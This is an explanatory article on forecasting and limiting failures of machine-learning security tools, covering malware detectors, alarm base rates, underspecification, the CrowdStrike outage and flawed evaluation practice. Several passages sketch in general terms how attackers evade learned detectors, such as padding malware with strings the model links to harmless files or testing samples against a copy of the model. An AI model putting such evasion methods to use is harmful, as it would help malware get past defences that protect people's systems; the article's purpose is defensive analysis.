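# Predicting and bounding failures of AI systems used in cyber defence

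## Learned security systems and what predicting their failures means

In machine learning, engineers collect examples and use an algorithm to fit a rule to them instead of writing the rule by hand. In computer security, the examples are files, network connections, logins and similar events, often labelled as harmless or malicious. The fitted rule, called a learned security model, assesses new items of the same kind or, in some systems, selects a defensive action. Security companies use these models for threats that hand-written rules don't cover, especially malicious software (malware) that nobody has catalogued yet. The models also make mistakes, and people who rely on them want to know in advance how many to expect, which inputs will cause them, and how an attacker could exploit them.

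### Three kinds of system

The most familiar kind of learned security system gives a score to a file or a stretch of network traffic. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector of this kind, along with data on the 3.2 million files used to train and test it. The accompanying software turns each file into 2,568 numbers, called features, which measure properties such as the file's size, how random its bytes look, and whether the program carries a signing certificate issued by its own maker. The model is a long series of decision trees. Each tree sorts the file through yes-or-no splits on features and ends in a number, and the score is the sum of these numbers.

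Because a tree applies its splits one after another, the effect of one feature can depend on the value of another, which is called an interaction. For example, a home-made certificate may mean little on a small in-house tool but more on a file whose header is also malformed. With 2,568 features, about 3.3 million pairs and 2.8 billion triples could interact in this way.

A detector raises an alarm when an item's score exceeds a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more malware but also flags more harmless files, so two figures are needed to describe a detector's performance. The true-positive rate is the share of malicious items that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the EMBER2024 model flagged 94.48% of malicious files.

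An autonomous defender chooses actions and carries them out without a person approving each one. Developers can build one by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score. In *The Role of Machine Learning in Cybersecurity*, Apruzzese, Laskov and colleagues (2022) describe how the developer defines the actions open to the model and the reward that follows from their effects, and the model then learns through an automated feedback loop. For example, in a simulated office with a dozen computers and a payroll server, the defender could at every step wait, cut a computer off the network, or restore one from a backup. It would lose points while the simulated attacker holds a machine, and fewer points while a machine is offline. Hoffman (2021), in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense*, described early experiments with systems that would rearrange a network during an attack to hinder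 the attacker. A false alarm from an autonomous defender can take the payroll server down when there is no attack, whereas one from a file detector wastes an analyst's time.

The newest kind of learned security system uses a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, to investigate alerts raised by other tools. *I2C-GRPO* (2026), a paper on alerts about attempts to flood a network with traffic, attributes the appeal of such agents to their ability to state hypotheses, ask follow-up questions, use tools and give reasons an analyst can read. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested such agents on 1,247 alerts from four days of recorded activity, 225 of them caused by an attack. The model received one alert at a time, searched the organisation's logs for related activity, and dismissed the alert or escalated it to a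 person. With GPT-4.1, a model released in April 2025, the best of five common ways of organising the work wrongly dismissed 40.4% of the attack alerts, and the worst 70.2%.

### One file through a layered product

Commercial products do not send every file to a single model. *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (Kaya, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives a simplified description of the usual arrangement, based on vendors' public documentation. Suppose a program arrives as an e-mail attachment disguised as an invoice.

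The product first compares the file with a blocklist of known malware and with signatures, which are patterns that analysts have taken from earlier malicious files. An attacker can get past both checks by scrambling the program so that its bytes no longer match. If neither check finds a match, a static model scores the file without running it, much as the EMBER2024 detector does. If the score is in the middle of the range, the program will run when the user clicks on it, and a behavioural model analyses its trace, the sequence of actions (such as opening files or starting other processes) it performs on that computer. If the model flags the trace, the product can quarantine or delete the file or alert someone. But the malware is already running by then, and Kaya and colleagues count that as an infection.

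Each layer receives only what the earlier ones left undecided, so multiplying the miss rates of layers tested separately tends to underestimate how much malware the whole chain misses. If three layers each miss 10% of malware when tested separately, the chain would miss 0.1% if those misses were unrelated. But they tend to overlap, because a file that hides its purpose from one check is often hard for the next one to classify.

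Joyce and colleagues collected 6,315 malicious files that all of the roughly 70 antivirus products on VirusTotal, a public scanning service, had initially missed, and ran their own model on them. On ordinary test files, the model scored a randomly chosen malicious file lower than a randomly chosen harmless one about 0.3% of the time. This rose to about 4.6% when the malicious files were ones the products had missed. The area under the precision-recall curve fell much more steeply, from 0.997 to 0.572, but that measure also drops when malicious files are rarer, and they made up half of the ordinary test set and only 2% of the hard one. A behavioural model's score on a general collection of malware is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work at the end of a chain, after other detectors have filtered the files, and Kaya and colleagues found a wide gap between the two.

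### Why rare attacks make for bad alarms

The base rate is the share of all items that are malicious before any test is applied, and in most security work it is tiny. Take a company that logs 10 million events a day, 100 of them malicious. Give it a detector with a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a setting ten times stricter than the one quoted for EMBER2024. The detector catches 95 malicious events. It also flags 0.1% of the other 9,999,900, which makes about 10,000 false alarms. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. In general, with base rate $b$, true-positive rate $t$ and false-positive rate $f$,

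$$P(\text{malicious} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{b\,t}{b\,t + (1-b)\,f}$$

which here comes to 0.94%. Catching every single attack would lift that only to 0.99%. Cutting the false-positive rate to one in 100,000 would lift it to 49%.

Ignoring $b$ in such a calculation is the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) considers a small installation with a million log records and two intrusions a day, each intrusion appearing in ten records. Even a detector that never missed an intrusion would need a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson concluded that these systems are limited more by how well they suppress false alarms than by how well they recognise attacks. This is partly because operators stop trusting a device that raises too many false alarms. From studies of operators in places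 like power stations and paper mills, he judged that most would have lost faith in a device by the time half of its alarms were false.

He acknowledged that his inputs were assumptions, and the answer depends a good deal on what counts as one event. Grouping a day's records by user would raise the base rate sharply. The base rate is also higher after other tools have discarded most of the harmless activity, which is why 18% of the alerts that Tsegai and colleagues used came from an attack.

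The same arithmetic makes plain accuracy useless as a measure, as Apruzzese and colleagues stress. The detector in the example is right 99.9% of the time, but one that never raised an alarm would be right 99.999% of the time. The arithmetic also makes misses hard to find. A company can count its false alarms every day, but it has no comparable way to count its misses, because the five malicious events the detector missed lie among nearly ten million that raised no alarm. An analyst who checked those events at random would find about one malicious event in every two million.

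### Outside the closed world

The harm caused by errors was only part of the case Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson made in *Outside the Closed World* (2010), which critics of learned intrusion detection still start from. They argued that machine learning does best at finding more of what its training examples already contain, in settings where mistakes do little harm, such as book recommendation. Intrusion detection often means finding something that no training example resembles, in traffic that varies enormously between networks and from hour to hour. An alarm may establish only that something is unusual, so somebody still has to work out whether it is hostile.

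Husák, Manoj and Kumar wrote in *Machine Learning in Intrusion Detection* (2024) that the situation seemed unchanged. That seems right for some of the field but too pessimistic for the rest. Sommer and Paxson's argument applies most strongly to anomaly detection, in which a model learns what normal traffic looks like and flags departures from it. A malware detector trained on over a million labelled malicious files and over a million labelled benign ones is much closer to the tasks at which machine learning succeeds. Sommer and Paxson also observed that hardly anyone used the technology in practice, but this is out of date. Apruzzese and colleagues cite a survey in which over 90% of companies already had some machine learning in their defensive tools, which Apruzzese and colleagues interpret as mostly anomaly detection.

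The point about training data has held up better. Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on, and concept drift is distribution shift that happens over time. Security data goes out of date quickly, which the *Communications of the ACM* commentary *Machine Learning in Computer Security is Difficult to Fix* attributes partly to ordinary software updates and partly to attackers who keep trying to evade the models.

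Attackers can also target the model itself, for example through evasion, which means changing a malicious item so that the model lets it through but it still does harm. Hoffman recounts how researchers took apart a commercial antivirus engine and found that its model strongly associated certain character sequences with harmless files. When they added those sequences to malware, the engine let it through. The sequences were a spurious feature, a variable that predicts the label in the collected data but has no lasting link to whether a file is malicious.

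### Three different predictions

A buyer who asks when a learned security system will fail could mean any of three things, and evidence that answers one of these questions may be useless for the others.

The buyer may want to know whether the model will misjudge the item now in front of it, so that the product can pass that item to a person. One possible warning sign in Tsegai and colleagues' records is that the language model often searched the logs, found nothing, and closed the alert. Across the five designs, 1,148 investigations ended in dismissal without a single record found, and 211 of those alerts (18.4%) came from the attack. Since 18.0% of all alerts came from the attack, dismissing an alert on no evidence was about as accurate as closing alerts at random. This sign is still not enough to identify the wrong verdicts, because more than four in five of these dismissals were correct.

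Predicting failures can also mean forecasting the overall error rate for the next quarter. The EMBER2024 test comes close to this, since Joyce and colleagues trained their model on 52 weeks of files and tested it on the following 12 weeks. Such a forecast helps with staffing and with deciding when to retrain, a question on which Husák and colleagues found no settled answer in the literature. It doesn't identify which files the model will misclassify, and it depends on the next quarter's files coming from much the same sources, in much the same mixture, as the last quarter's.

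Predicting which new attack will succeed is harder than predicting the overall miss rate, because success depends on what the attacker decides to do after examining the defence. The EMBER2024 model missed 5.5% of the malicious files in its test. If attackers keep sending the same mix of files, about 5.5% will get through. But if one attacker can test files against a copy of the model and send only those that pass, all of that attacker's files will get through, even though the model hasn't changed. A quarterly forecast of the overall miss rate could still be correct if that attacker sends only a small share of the malware.

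### Explaining a failure and forecasting one

Failure analysis establishes why a system went wrong, whereas forecasting predicts what will go wrong, and new data can refute the prediction. The study of alert investigation shows how people easily confuse the two.

Tsegai and colleagues analysed the failures carefully, and their diagnosis is persuasive. Besides the empty searches, they found that asking the model to check its own conclusion usually made the results worse. In one design, this corrected 25 wrong decisions but made 132 right ones wrong. They then built a system in which a separate agent challenges each proposed verdict and another judges the dispute, with a stricter standard for dismissing an alert. On the alerts they studied, the share of attacks missed fell from 40.4% to 3.1%.

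The 3.1% figure is much less trustworthy as a forecast for another network, because failures on these same alerts had shaped the redesign and the alerts all came from a single attack scenario. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two detection rules that never fired on harmless activity. A filter that escalated everything from those two rules would have missed 2.2% of the attack alerts and raised no false alarms, which beats every language model in the study. There is little reason to expect that filter to work on another network, even though it fits those four days of data almost perfectly.

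Specialists disagree about how many of these failures anyone can predict, and what to do about the rest. Some think the variables in these systems interact in too many ways for anyone to foresee every failure, so organisations should plan for surprises. Others blame most of the surprises on careless evaluation, and want tests with newer data, realistic base rates and attackers who adapt. Those who take a more mathematical approach look for certificates, which are proofs that a model's output stays the same under every change of a stated kind and size. Engineers who run these systems day to day tend to focus on monitoring, retraining and abstention, in which the model makes no decision and the case goes to a person or another tool. Others prefer to limit the system's powers so that a mistake nobody predicted does little damage. Hoffman took roughly this position when he advised decision-makers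 to assume that machine learning will never be foolproof.

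## The case that interactions make failures unforeseeable

Nobody can test every input to a learned security model, which is the simplest reason to expect surprises from it. A model that uses the answers to 100 yes-or-no questions about a file has $2^{100}$ possible inputs, or about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$. Checking them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years. The EMBER2024 detector has 2,568 features, and many of them can take far more than two values.

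This count proves little on its own. If each feature added a fixed amount to the score, a tester could work out the score for every combination from 101 measurements: one with none of the features, and one with each feature alone. The number of combinations becomes a problem when features interact, because a feature's effect in one file may then be a poor guide to its effect in another.

### Effects that no single variable shows

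Suppose a company tries to spot stolen passwords by recording whether each login came from abroad and whether the employee was abroad at the time. A login is malicious when exactly one of these is true.

| Login from abroad | Employee abroad | Label |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Harmless |
| Yes | No | Malicious |
| No | Yes | Malicious |
| Yes | Yes | Harmless |

If the four cases are equally common, half of the foreign logins are malicious, and so are half of the domestic ones. The same goes for logins by employees who are travelling and employees who aren't. An analyst who compared the rates one variable at a time would find no effect and might discard both variables, even though together they classify every login correctly.

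The same thing can happen with more variables. If a label depends on whether an odd number of ten variables are present, knowing any nine of them can be no help in predicting it. An analyst searching 100 variables for such a group would have about 17 trillion groups of ten to consider.

Real security data is rarely this difficult. Malware has to do recognisable things, such as opening files or contacting a server, and many features carry some signal on their own. But milder versions of the problem are plausible. For example, a feature that matters a great deal in one small family of programs can look useless when an analyst averages over all programs.

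### Models with the same score and different failures

A good score on a sample of combinations does not guarantee good behaviour on the rest. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed one reason why in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Many different models can fit the training and test data equally well but behave differently in use, a problem they called underspecification. Training produces one of these models more or less arbitrarily, and nobody can tell from the test score how that model will behave in use.

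Their simplest example is an epidemic forecast with two unknowns, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the number of days $D$ that a person stays infectious. Early in the epidemic, infections grow at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$, so early data can determine only that difference. Infections grow at a rate of 0.2 a day if $\beta$ is 0.3 and $D$ is 10, but also if $\beta$ is 0.7 and $D$ is 2. Both pairs fit the early weeks, but in the standard equations about 30% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair and under 5% with the second. More data from the early weeks would give almost no help in telling which pair is right.

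D'Amour and colleagues then looked for the same problem in large models. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, on the same images with the same settings, changing only the random seed, which fixes the random choices made in training. On ordinary test images the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary images was little or no help in predicting its score on the pixelated ones. Even on the ordinary images, two copies gave different answers 16% of the time on average.

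If malware detectors behave similarly, a security team could retrain one on the same data and get a detector that scores the same but misses different files.

Underspecification produces faults that vary between copies of a model. In a mathematical analysis of a simple neural network, D'Amour and colleagues found that a small, carefully chosen shift in the inputs could triple one network's error while hardly affecting another with the same test error. Spurious features, which researchers have also found in intrusion detectors, are a different problem. D'Amour and colleagues give the example of a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink predicted the label in the collected data, so any model that fitted the data as well as possible would use it, and an engineer who found the fault in one copy could expect it in the next.

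Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) concluded in *Predicting is not Understanding* that ordinary test scores can't identify which model will perform best on changed data unless the tester makes further assumptions. But they also offered a way to look for the problem in advance, by training several models at once and forcing them to rely on different features. If several of these models do well on the test data, that data doesn't determine which features matter, and an expert can try to decide.

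None of D'Amour and colleagues' experiments used malware or network traffic. Their results also support the idea of unforeseeable failure less than they first appear to. Accuracy fell from 76% to 20% on pixelated images, far more than it varied between copies, so testing one copy on those images would have revealed most of the trouble with the other 49. The difficulty is thinking of pixelated images beforehand. A security team likewise has no complete list of the ways next year's malware will differ from this year's.

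### Changing anything changes everything

In practice, a model is part of a larger system that people keep modifying. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, describes how such systems become entangled. The weight that training gives each feature depends on all the others, so changing one can alter the importance of the rest. The paper calls this the CACE principle, for "Changing Anything Changes Everything", and applies it to training settings and the choice of data as well as to features.

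Suppose a malware detector relies partly on whether a file carries a signing certificate and partly on how random its bytes look. If malware authors start signing their files, the next round of training will probably make the detector rely less on the certificate and more on the randomness. The new model may then flag a harmless compressed program that the old one passed, although the program has not changed.

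Entanglement also means that improving a component can make the whole system worse. Suppose two detectors each miss ten files, with no overlap, and the product raises an alarm if either detector does, so it misses nothing. An engineer then replaces one detector with a better one that misses only five files, but the other detector also misses those five, so the product now misses them too. Sculley and colleagues warned about this in systems that combine several models, which often work well because the models make unrelated errors.

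Some of their other examples involve connections the engineers don't know about. A model may have learned to compensate for an error in one of its input features, so it will break if another team corrects the error. Other programs may use a model's output without the model's owners knowing. A model can also influence its own future training data. A malware detector could do this by deleting suspicious files before anyone records what they do, leaving its successor fewer examples to learn from.

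Sculley and colleagues wrote from experience and didn't measure how often these problems occur or how much damage they do. Taken literally, "everything" is an exaggeration, because a model's weights don't change until somebody retrains it, and many changes have effects too small to matter. Sculley and colleagues also proposed remedies, such as freezing a copy of a feature until engineers have vetted the new version, removing features that contribute little, and tracking results separately for different kinds of input. They take work, and a frozen feature can become outdated, but they make surprises less likely without anyone having to predict each one.

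### Cohen's proof about viruses

Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, proved mathematically that no detector can distinguish viruses from all other programs without ever making a mistake. His proof covers viruses that infect other programs by inserting a copy of themselves, possibly altered.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose somebody has written a perfect detector, $D$. An attacker writes a program that contains $D$ and runs $D$ on itself. If $D$ classifies the program as a virus, the program infects nothing, so it isn't a virus and $D$ is wrong. If $D$ classifies it as not a virus, the program infects other files, and $D$ is wrong again. Since $D$ was supposed to be right about every program, no such detector can exist. Selcuk, Orhan and Batur reviewed similar results for other tasks in malware analysis, including detecting when a program unpacks hidden code and when it waits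 for a trigger before acting.

The proof rules out a virus detector that is right about every possible program, but it doesn't show how many programs a detector must get wrong, or whether anyone would ever write them. It is consistent with a detector that makes one mistake in a trillion files, and with an unusable one that catches every virus by blocking every program. The proof applies equally to hand-written rules and learned models, and doesn't depend on how many variables interact, so it adds very little to the argument from complexity.

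Cohen noted that for any particular virus, some detection scheme can catch it, and that a defender might accept false alarms and misses to catch a large number of viruses. Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, likewise concluded that defenders should aim for methods that work well in practice.

A less formal remark of Cohen's is more relevant to forecasting. Although any given virus can be caught by some detection scheme, he noted, any given scheme can also be evaded by some virus. In his example, a detector looks for the number 1234567 on a program's first line, and an attacker gets past it by changing the line to 123456. Because a determined attacker can adapt in this way, it is difficult to forecast a detector's failures from its past miss rate.

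### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow made the best-known general argument that some failures are unforeseeable. He developed it after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a small local fault and the operators' mistaken picture of the plant led to a crisis. In Perrow's *Normal Accidents*, the risk depends on a system's interactive complexity and how tightly coupled it is. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) defines both. Interactive complexity is the potential for components to interact in unplanned ways, producing events that operators can't see or can't immediately understand. In a tightly coupled system, a change in one part quickly affects many others, which leaves little time to intervene.

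Perrow argued that a system with both properties will eventually have an accident that nobody could have foreseen or prevented. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the design, even if they are rare. Adding safeguards may not help, since each one brings new parts that can interact with the old ones. Dulac and colleagues give the example of the Fermi reactor in Michigan, where in 1966 a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as a safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, causing part of the core to melt. Security software carries a similar risk, because it is a safeguard with deep access to the computers it protects.

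Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers replied that some organisations run hazardous operations for long periods with very few accidents. They studied air traffic control and aircraft carriers, among others, and called them high-reliability organisations. They credited this record to technical expertise, constant attention to small problems, and a willingness to let front-line workers depart from the rules in a crisis.

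*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) criticised both sides. Perrow's chart put aircraft and nuclear weapons among the complex, tightly coupled systems, yet commercial aviation has a very low accident rate and no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident. The chart put manufacturing at the safe end, although many oil refineries and chemical plants have high accident rates. Perrow himself had acknowledged that he might have judged some systems complex partly because they had accidents, which would make his argument circular.

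The high-reliability researchers had a different problem, which was their reliance on air traffic control as an example. According to Leveson and colleagues, air traffic control is safe because engineers deliberately made it loosely coupled. They divided the airspace into sectors and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake in time. Its safety record is therefore weak evidence about how to run a tightly coupled system.

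Leveson argues that complexity and coupling are largely design choices, and that engineers often accept more of both in exchange for efficiency. Engineers can also limit the harm from an accident without knowing its cause. As Dulac and colleagues point out, a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without predicting every way the ship might sink. This is the most useful reply to Perrow because engineers can act on it while accepting that some failures are unforeseeable.

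Attackers make dangerous interactions a harder problem in security products than in industrial plants. A combination of events that occurs by chance once a century in a power station will probably stay that rare, but an attacker may search for a dangerous combination in a security product and can use it every day after finding it.

### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 an update from the security company CrowdStrike sent more than 8 million Windows computers into repeated restarts, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes the faulty update as a set of matching rules, developed by the company's engineers and separate from the AI models in the same product. The outage is relevant because commercial products surround learned models with this kind of software.

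In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a new type of rule for attacks that abuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. The definition of this type listed 21 input fields, but the code that fed the rules supplied only 20 values. The mismatch did no harm for months because every rule had a wildcard in the 21st field, which matches any value, so the software never tried to read the missing one.

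One of the new rules released on 19 July required a particular value in the 21st field. The software looked for a 21st item in a list of 20, read memory beyond the end of the list, and crashed. Because this part of the product ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system, Windows crashed too.

Several checks could have caught the mistake. CrowdStrike's automated tests used 12 cases, all with a wildcard in the 21st field. Its stress test used a rule designed to match any value. A separate program, the validator, examined the new rules before release, but its developers had assumed that all 21 values would arrive. The earlier rules had also worked on customers' machines. CrowdStrike didn't release the new rules in stages, so it couldn't see the crash on a small group of machines first.

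CrowdStrike blamed the combination of the mismatch, the code's failure to check the length of the list, and the missing test. This closely resembles one of Perrow's accidents, in which several small faults combine and the damage spreads before anyone can step in. But it is a poor example of an unforeseeable accident, because reading past the end of a list is one of the most familiar programming errors, and a single test with a specific value in the 21st field would have exposed it.

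The company's remedies were ordinary too. Its build tools now check that the number of fields matches, and its tests try a specific value in every field. It began testing each new rule and releasing rules to larger and larger groups of machines, pausing after each step to look for problems. Customers can also choose when and where to install the updates. In the most general code fix, the software checks the length of the list before reading from it. This check works like Dulac and colleagues' lifeboat, because it prevents this kind of crash without anyone having to predict which rule would cause it.

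### How many variables a failure needs

A single field with a kind of value that nobody had tested triggered the CrowdStrike crash. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has studied how common such simple triggers are. According to NIST's *Our Research Program*, all or nearly all of the failures in thousands of software failure reports involved at most six interacting variables. NIST also found that most involved only one or two. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) cite investigations in which testing every pair of values could have identified between 50% and 97% of software faults. The evidence has limits, and an early NIST summary of six studies, *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, called it "certainly not conclusive".

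If each failure does depend on only a few variables, testers can ignore most of the $10^{30}$ combinations. They can use combinatorial testing, which aims for a set of tests in which every small group of variables takes every combination of values at least once. Ten tests are enough to do this for every pair among 100 yes-or-no variables.

A construction that Dwyer and Stevens (2022), in *Covering arrays*, implemented for the mathematics program SageMath shows why. Write the ten tests as rows and the variables as columns, with a 1 where a variable is present and a 0 where it is absent. Give each variable a different column that starts with 0 and contains exactly five 1s. The number of such columns is

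$$\binom{9}{5} = 126$$

which is enough for 100 variables. Now take any two columns. Both start with 0, so the first test has both variables absent. Each column has five 1s in the remaining nine places, so the two must have a 1 in the same place at least once, and that test has both variables present. The columns differ but contain equally many 1s, so each must also have a 1 somewhere that the other has a 0. The ten tests therefore include all four combinations for every pair. Nine tests would cover at most 56 variables.

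Larger groups need more tests, but the number stays manageable. There are about 76 billion ways to choose six of the 100 variables and set their values. Each random test has a 1 in 64 chance of including any particular combination, so after about 1,600 tests a tester should expect fewer than one combination to remain untried. The counting argument therefore largely fails for software that follows NIST's rule. NIST reports that in multiple studies, tests of all four-way to six-way combinations found every fault that exhaustive testing found.

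This result probably does not carry over to learned models. Programmers tend to write conditions that depend on only a few variables, whereas a learned model may add up small contributions from hundreds of features. Suppose a detector lets malware through only when the file has at least 90 of 100 harmless-looking traits. No six traits are enough to cause that failure, so a set of tests could cover every six-way combination without including a file with 90 of the traits, and 1,600 random tests would almost certainly not include one. An attacker could still produce such a file by adding harmless material to malware, much as researchers did with the antivirus engine that Hoffman described.

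Testers would also need to know the correct label for each test input, because a wrong label is not obvious in the way a program crash is. A random combination of 2,568 feature values may not correspond to any file that could exist, in which case it has no correct label. Proving that no combination makes a model fail avoids trying them one by one, but for neural networks the proof can require a great deal of computation.

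Combinatorial testing is a better fit for the conditions in which a detector operates. A team could list file types, compression methods, operating system versions and product settings, then check that its tests cover every pair or triple of these values. It could test the surrounding software the same way, including the code that passes features to the model and the code that acts on its score. Those tests would catch many faults like CrowdStrike's, if the team had thought to include the relevant variable.

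## The case that better tests would remove most surprises

A detector that scored 99% in its developers' tests may do badly in an office because the tests were flawed. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) lists ten pitfalls that distort how researchers build and judge learned security models. Most of them make a model look better than it is. If such pitfalls are common, sound tests would have revealed many seemingly unforeseeable failures beforehand.

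### Ten mistakes in thirty papers

Arp and colleagues searched for the pitfalls in 30 papers from four leading security conferences, published over about ten years. Two reviewers read each paper, and a third helped settle disagreements. They gave each paper the benefit of the doubt, but every paper had at least three pitfalls. The table gives the share of papers in which each pitfall was fully present, as reported in *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2024), a shorter version of the study.

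| Stage | Pitfall | What goes wrong | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Sampling bias | The data doesn't represent what the model will meet in use | 60% |
| | Label inaccuracy | Some labels are wrong or change later | 10% |
| Design and training | Data snooping | The model learns from information it wouldn't have in use | 57% |
| | Spurious correlations | The model relies on accidents of how the data was collected | 20% |
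| | Biased parameter selection | Developers tune the settings on the test data | 10% |
| Measuring performance | Inappropriate baseline | Nobody compares the model with simpler methods | 20% |
| | Inappropriate measures | The reported figures hide errors that matter in use | 33% |
| | Base-rate fallacy | The conclusions ignore how rare attacks are | 10% |
| Deployment | Lab-only evaluation | Nobody examines the model under realistic conditions | 47% |
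| | Inappropriate threat model | Nobody considers attacks on the model itself | 17% |

Counting papers in which a pitfall was only partly present raises the share with sampling bias to 90% and the share with data snooping to 73%. Snooping is easy to do by accident. For example, a researcher who removes outliers using statistics from the whole dataset has let the test data influence the model, even if the model never trains on it.

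Arp and colleagues contacted 135 researchers whose papers they had reviewed. The 49 who replied all agreed that their own paper might have at least one pitfall, but their replies covered only 13 of the 30 papers. The review also covers academic research, mostly from the 2010s, so it is weaker evidence about how security companies test their products.

### What correcting the tests did

Arp and colleagues then corrected some of these mistakes in four case studies, the first of which involved Android apps. In a widely used public collection, most of the harmless apps come from the Google Play store and much of the malware comes from Chinese app stores. The researchers trained two detectors, Drebin and Opseqs, on 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play and 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese stores, then repeated the experiment with malicious apps from Google Play. The true-positive rate fell from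 96.4% to 84.6% for Drebin and from 88.3% to 73.4% for Opseqs. Drebin's accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, so a researcher who reported only accuracy would have missed the problem. One of the five strongest signs of a harmless app had been the address play.google.com, a spurious feature that helped the detector tell which store an app came from.

The second case was about identifying programmers from their code, using data from a Google programming competition in which 204 people solved the same eight problems. Many contestants pasted a personal template into every entry, often without using it. When Arp and colleagues removed unused code from the test files, the accuracy of two leading methods dropped by 48%. After they removed it from the training files as well and retrained the models, accuracy was only 6% and 7% below the original level. Most of the drop therefore came from the models'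 reliance on unused code that they didn't need.

In the other two cases, simple methods beat complicated ones. VulDeePecker, a neural network that looks for security flaws in source code, found 81.8% of the flaws at a false-positive rate of 2.9%, while a linear model one-eighteenth its size found 96.3%. Kitsune, an intrusion detector that feeds 115 features into a set of neural networks, flagged 88.2% of the malicious packets in a recorded infection at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. A rule that only counted packets in ten-second windows flagged 99.6%. The recorded attack was too conspicuous to justify a complex model and the interactions among 115 features that come with it. Arp and colleagues don't claim that counting packets would catch a real infection of this kind.

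Arp and colleagues chose case studies from areas in which they had published, and they acknowledge that this biased the selection. The drops therefore show how much damage a pitfall can do, but not how much it does on average.

### Testing in order of time

*TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024), whose writers include Arp and several of his co-authors, turned part of this advice into a procedure. Researchers often test malware detectors by cross-validation. They shuffle the data, divide it into, say, ten parts, train on nine and test on the tenth, then repeat until each part has served as the test. But malware comes in families of closely related programs, and shuffling will usually put some members of a family in the training data and others in the test. The detector has then already trained on relatives of the programs it is tested on, even when the family is new. In use, it would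 meet new families without that training.

Kan and colleagues set three rules to prevent this and related errors. The first is that every training item must be older than every test item. The second is that the harmless and malicious items in each test window must date from the same period. If all the malware is from 2015 and all the harmless apps are from 2018, a detector can separate them by looking for functions that Android's developers added between those years.

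The third rule is that the share of malware in the test must be realistic. Suppose a detector has a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%, and a researcher tests it on 1,000 apps. If 100 are malicious, it flags 80 of them along with 45 harmless apps, so 64% of its alarms are real. If 900 are malicious, it flags 720 of them and only 5 harmless apps, so 99% of its alarms are real, even though the detector is no better. Kan and colleagues used about 10% malware for Android, based on estimates that ranged from roughly 6% to 16%. Developers can still choose a different share for training.

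A detector tested this way gets a separate score for each month or week. To compare detectors, Kan and colleagues combine these scores into one figure, the area under time (AUT). If $f(k)$ is the score in period $k$ and there are $N$ periods,

$$\mathrm{AUT}(f,N)=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\frac{f(k)+f(k+1)}{2}$$

AUT uses the trapezoid rule, which averages each pair of neighbouring scores and then averages the results. Suppose a detector scores 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.40 in four successive months. The averages of neighbouring scores are 0.85, 0.75 and 0.55, so the AUT is 2.15 divided by 3, or about 0.72. A detector with the same scores in reverse order would have the same AUT even though it was improving, so the monthly scores are worth checking too.

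Kan and colleagues applied the procedure to 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018, of which 26,387 were malicious. They trained Drebin and a neural network called DeepDrebin on the 2014 apps, then tested both on the following 48 months without retraining. They measured F1, which is high only if a detector flags most of the malware and most of its alarms are real. In ten-fold cross-validation, Drebin scored 0.85 and DeepDrebin 0.84. In the time-ordered test, their AUTs were 0.50 and 0.49. Drebin's figure fell from 0.75 over the first three months to 0.14 over the last three. Kan and colleagues conclude that, because of bias in the usual tests, performance in practice can be up to 50% lower.

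The similar results for the two detectors are evidence against blaming these failures on interactions between features. Drebin is a linear model, which adds a fixed amount to the score for each feature, so features don't interact inside it. It still declined about as much as the neural network, which can represent interactions. A change in the apps over time is enough to explain most of the loss in both.

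The rules leave some problems unsolved. Kan and colleagues counted an app as harmless if no antivirus product on VirusTotal flagged it and as malicious if at least four did. They left out the apps in between, about 9% of the source collection, because including them could disadvantage detectors designed around a different cut-off. But Arp and colleagues advise against removing items with uncertain labels from test data. A detector in use has to judge those apps too, so even the lower scores may overstate how well the detectors work.

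Breaking the rules can also lower a score. When Kan and colleagues took harmless and malicious apps from different periods, Drebin's F1 score was 0.30, compared with 0.47 in the corresponding realistic test. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025) warns that a single split between past and future data can give a lucky result, and recommends repeating the test with a moving window. It adds that the 10% estimate for malware may be out of date.

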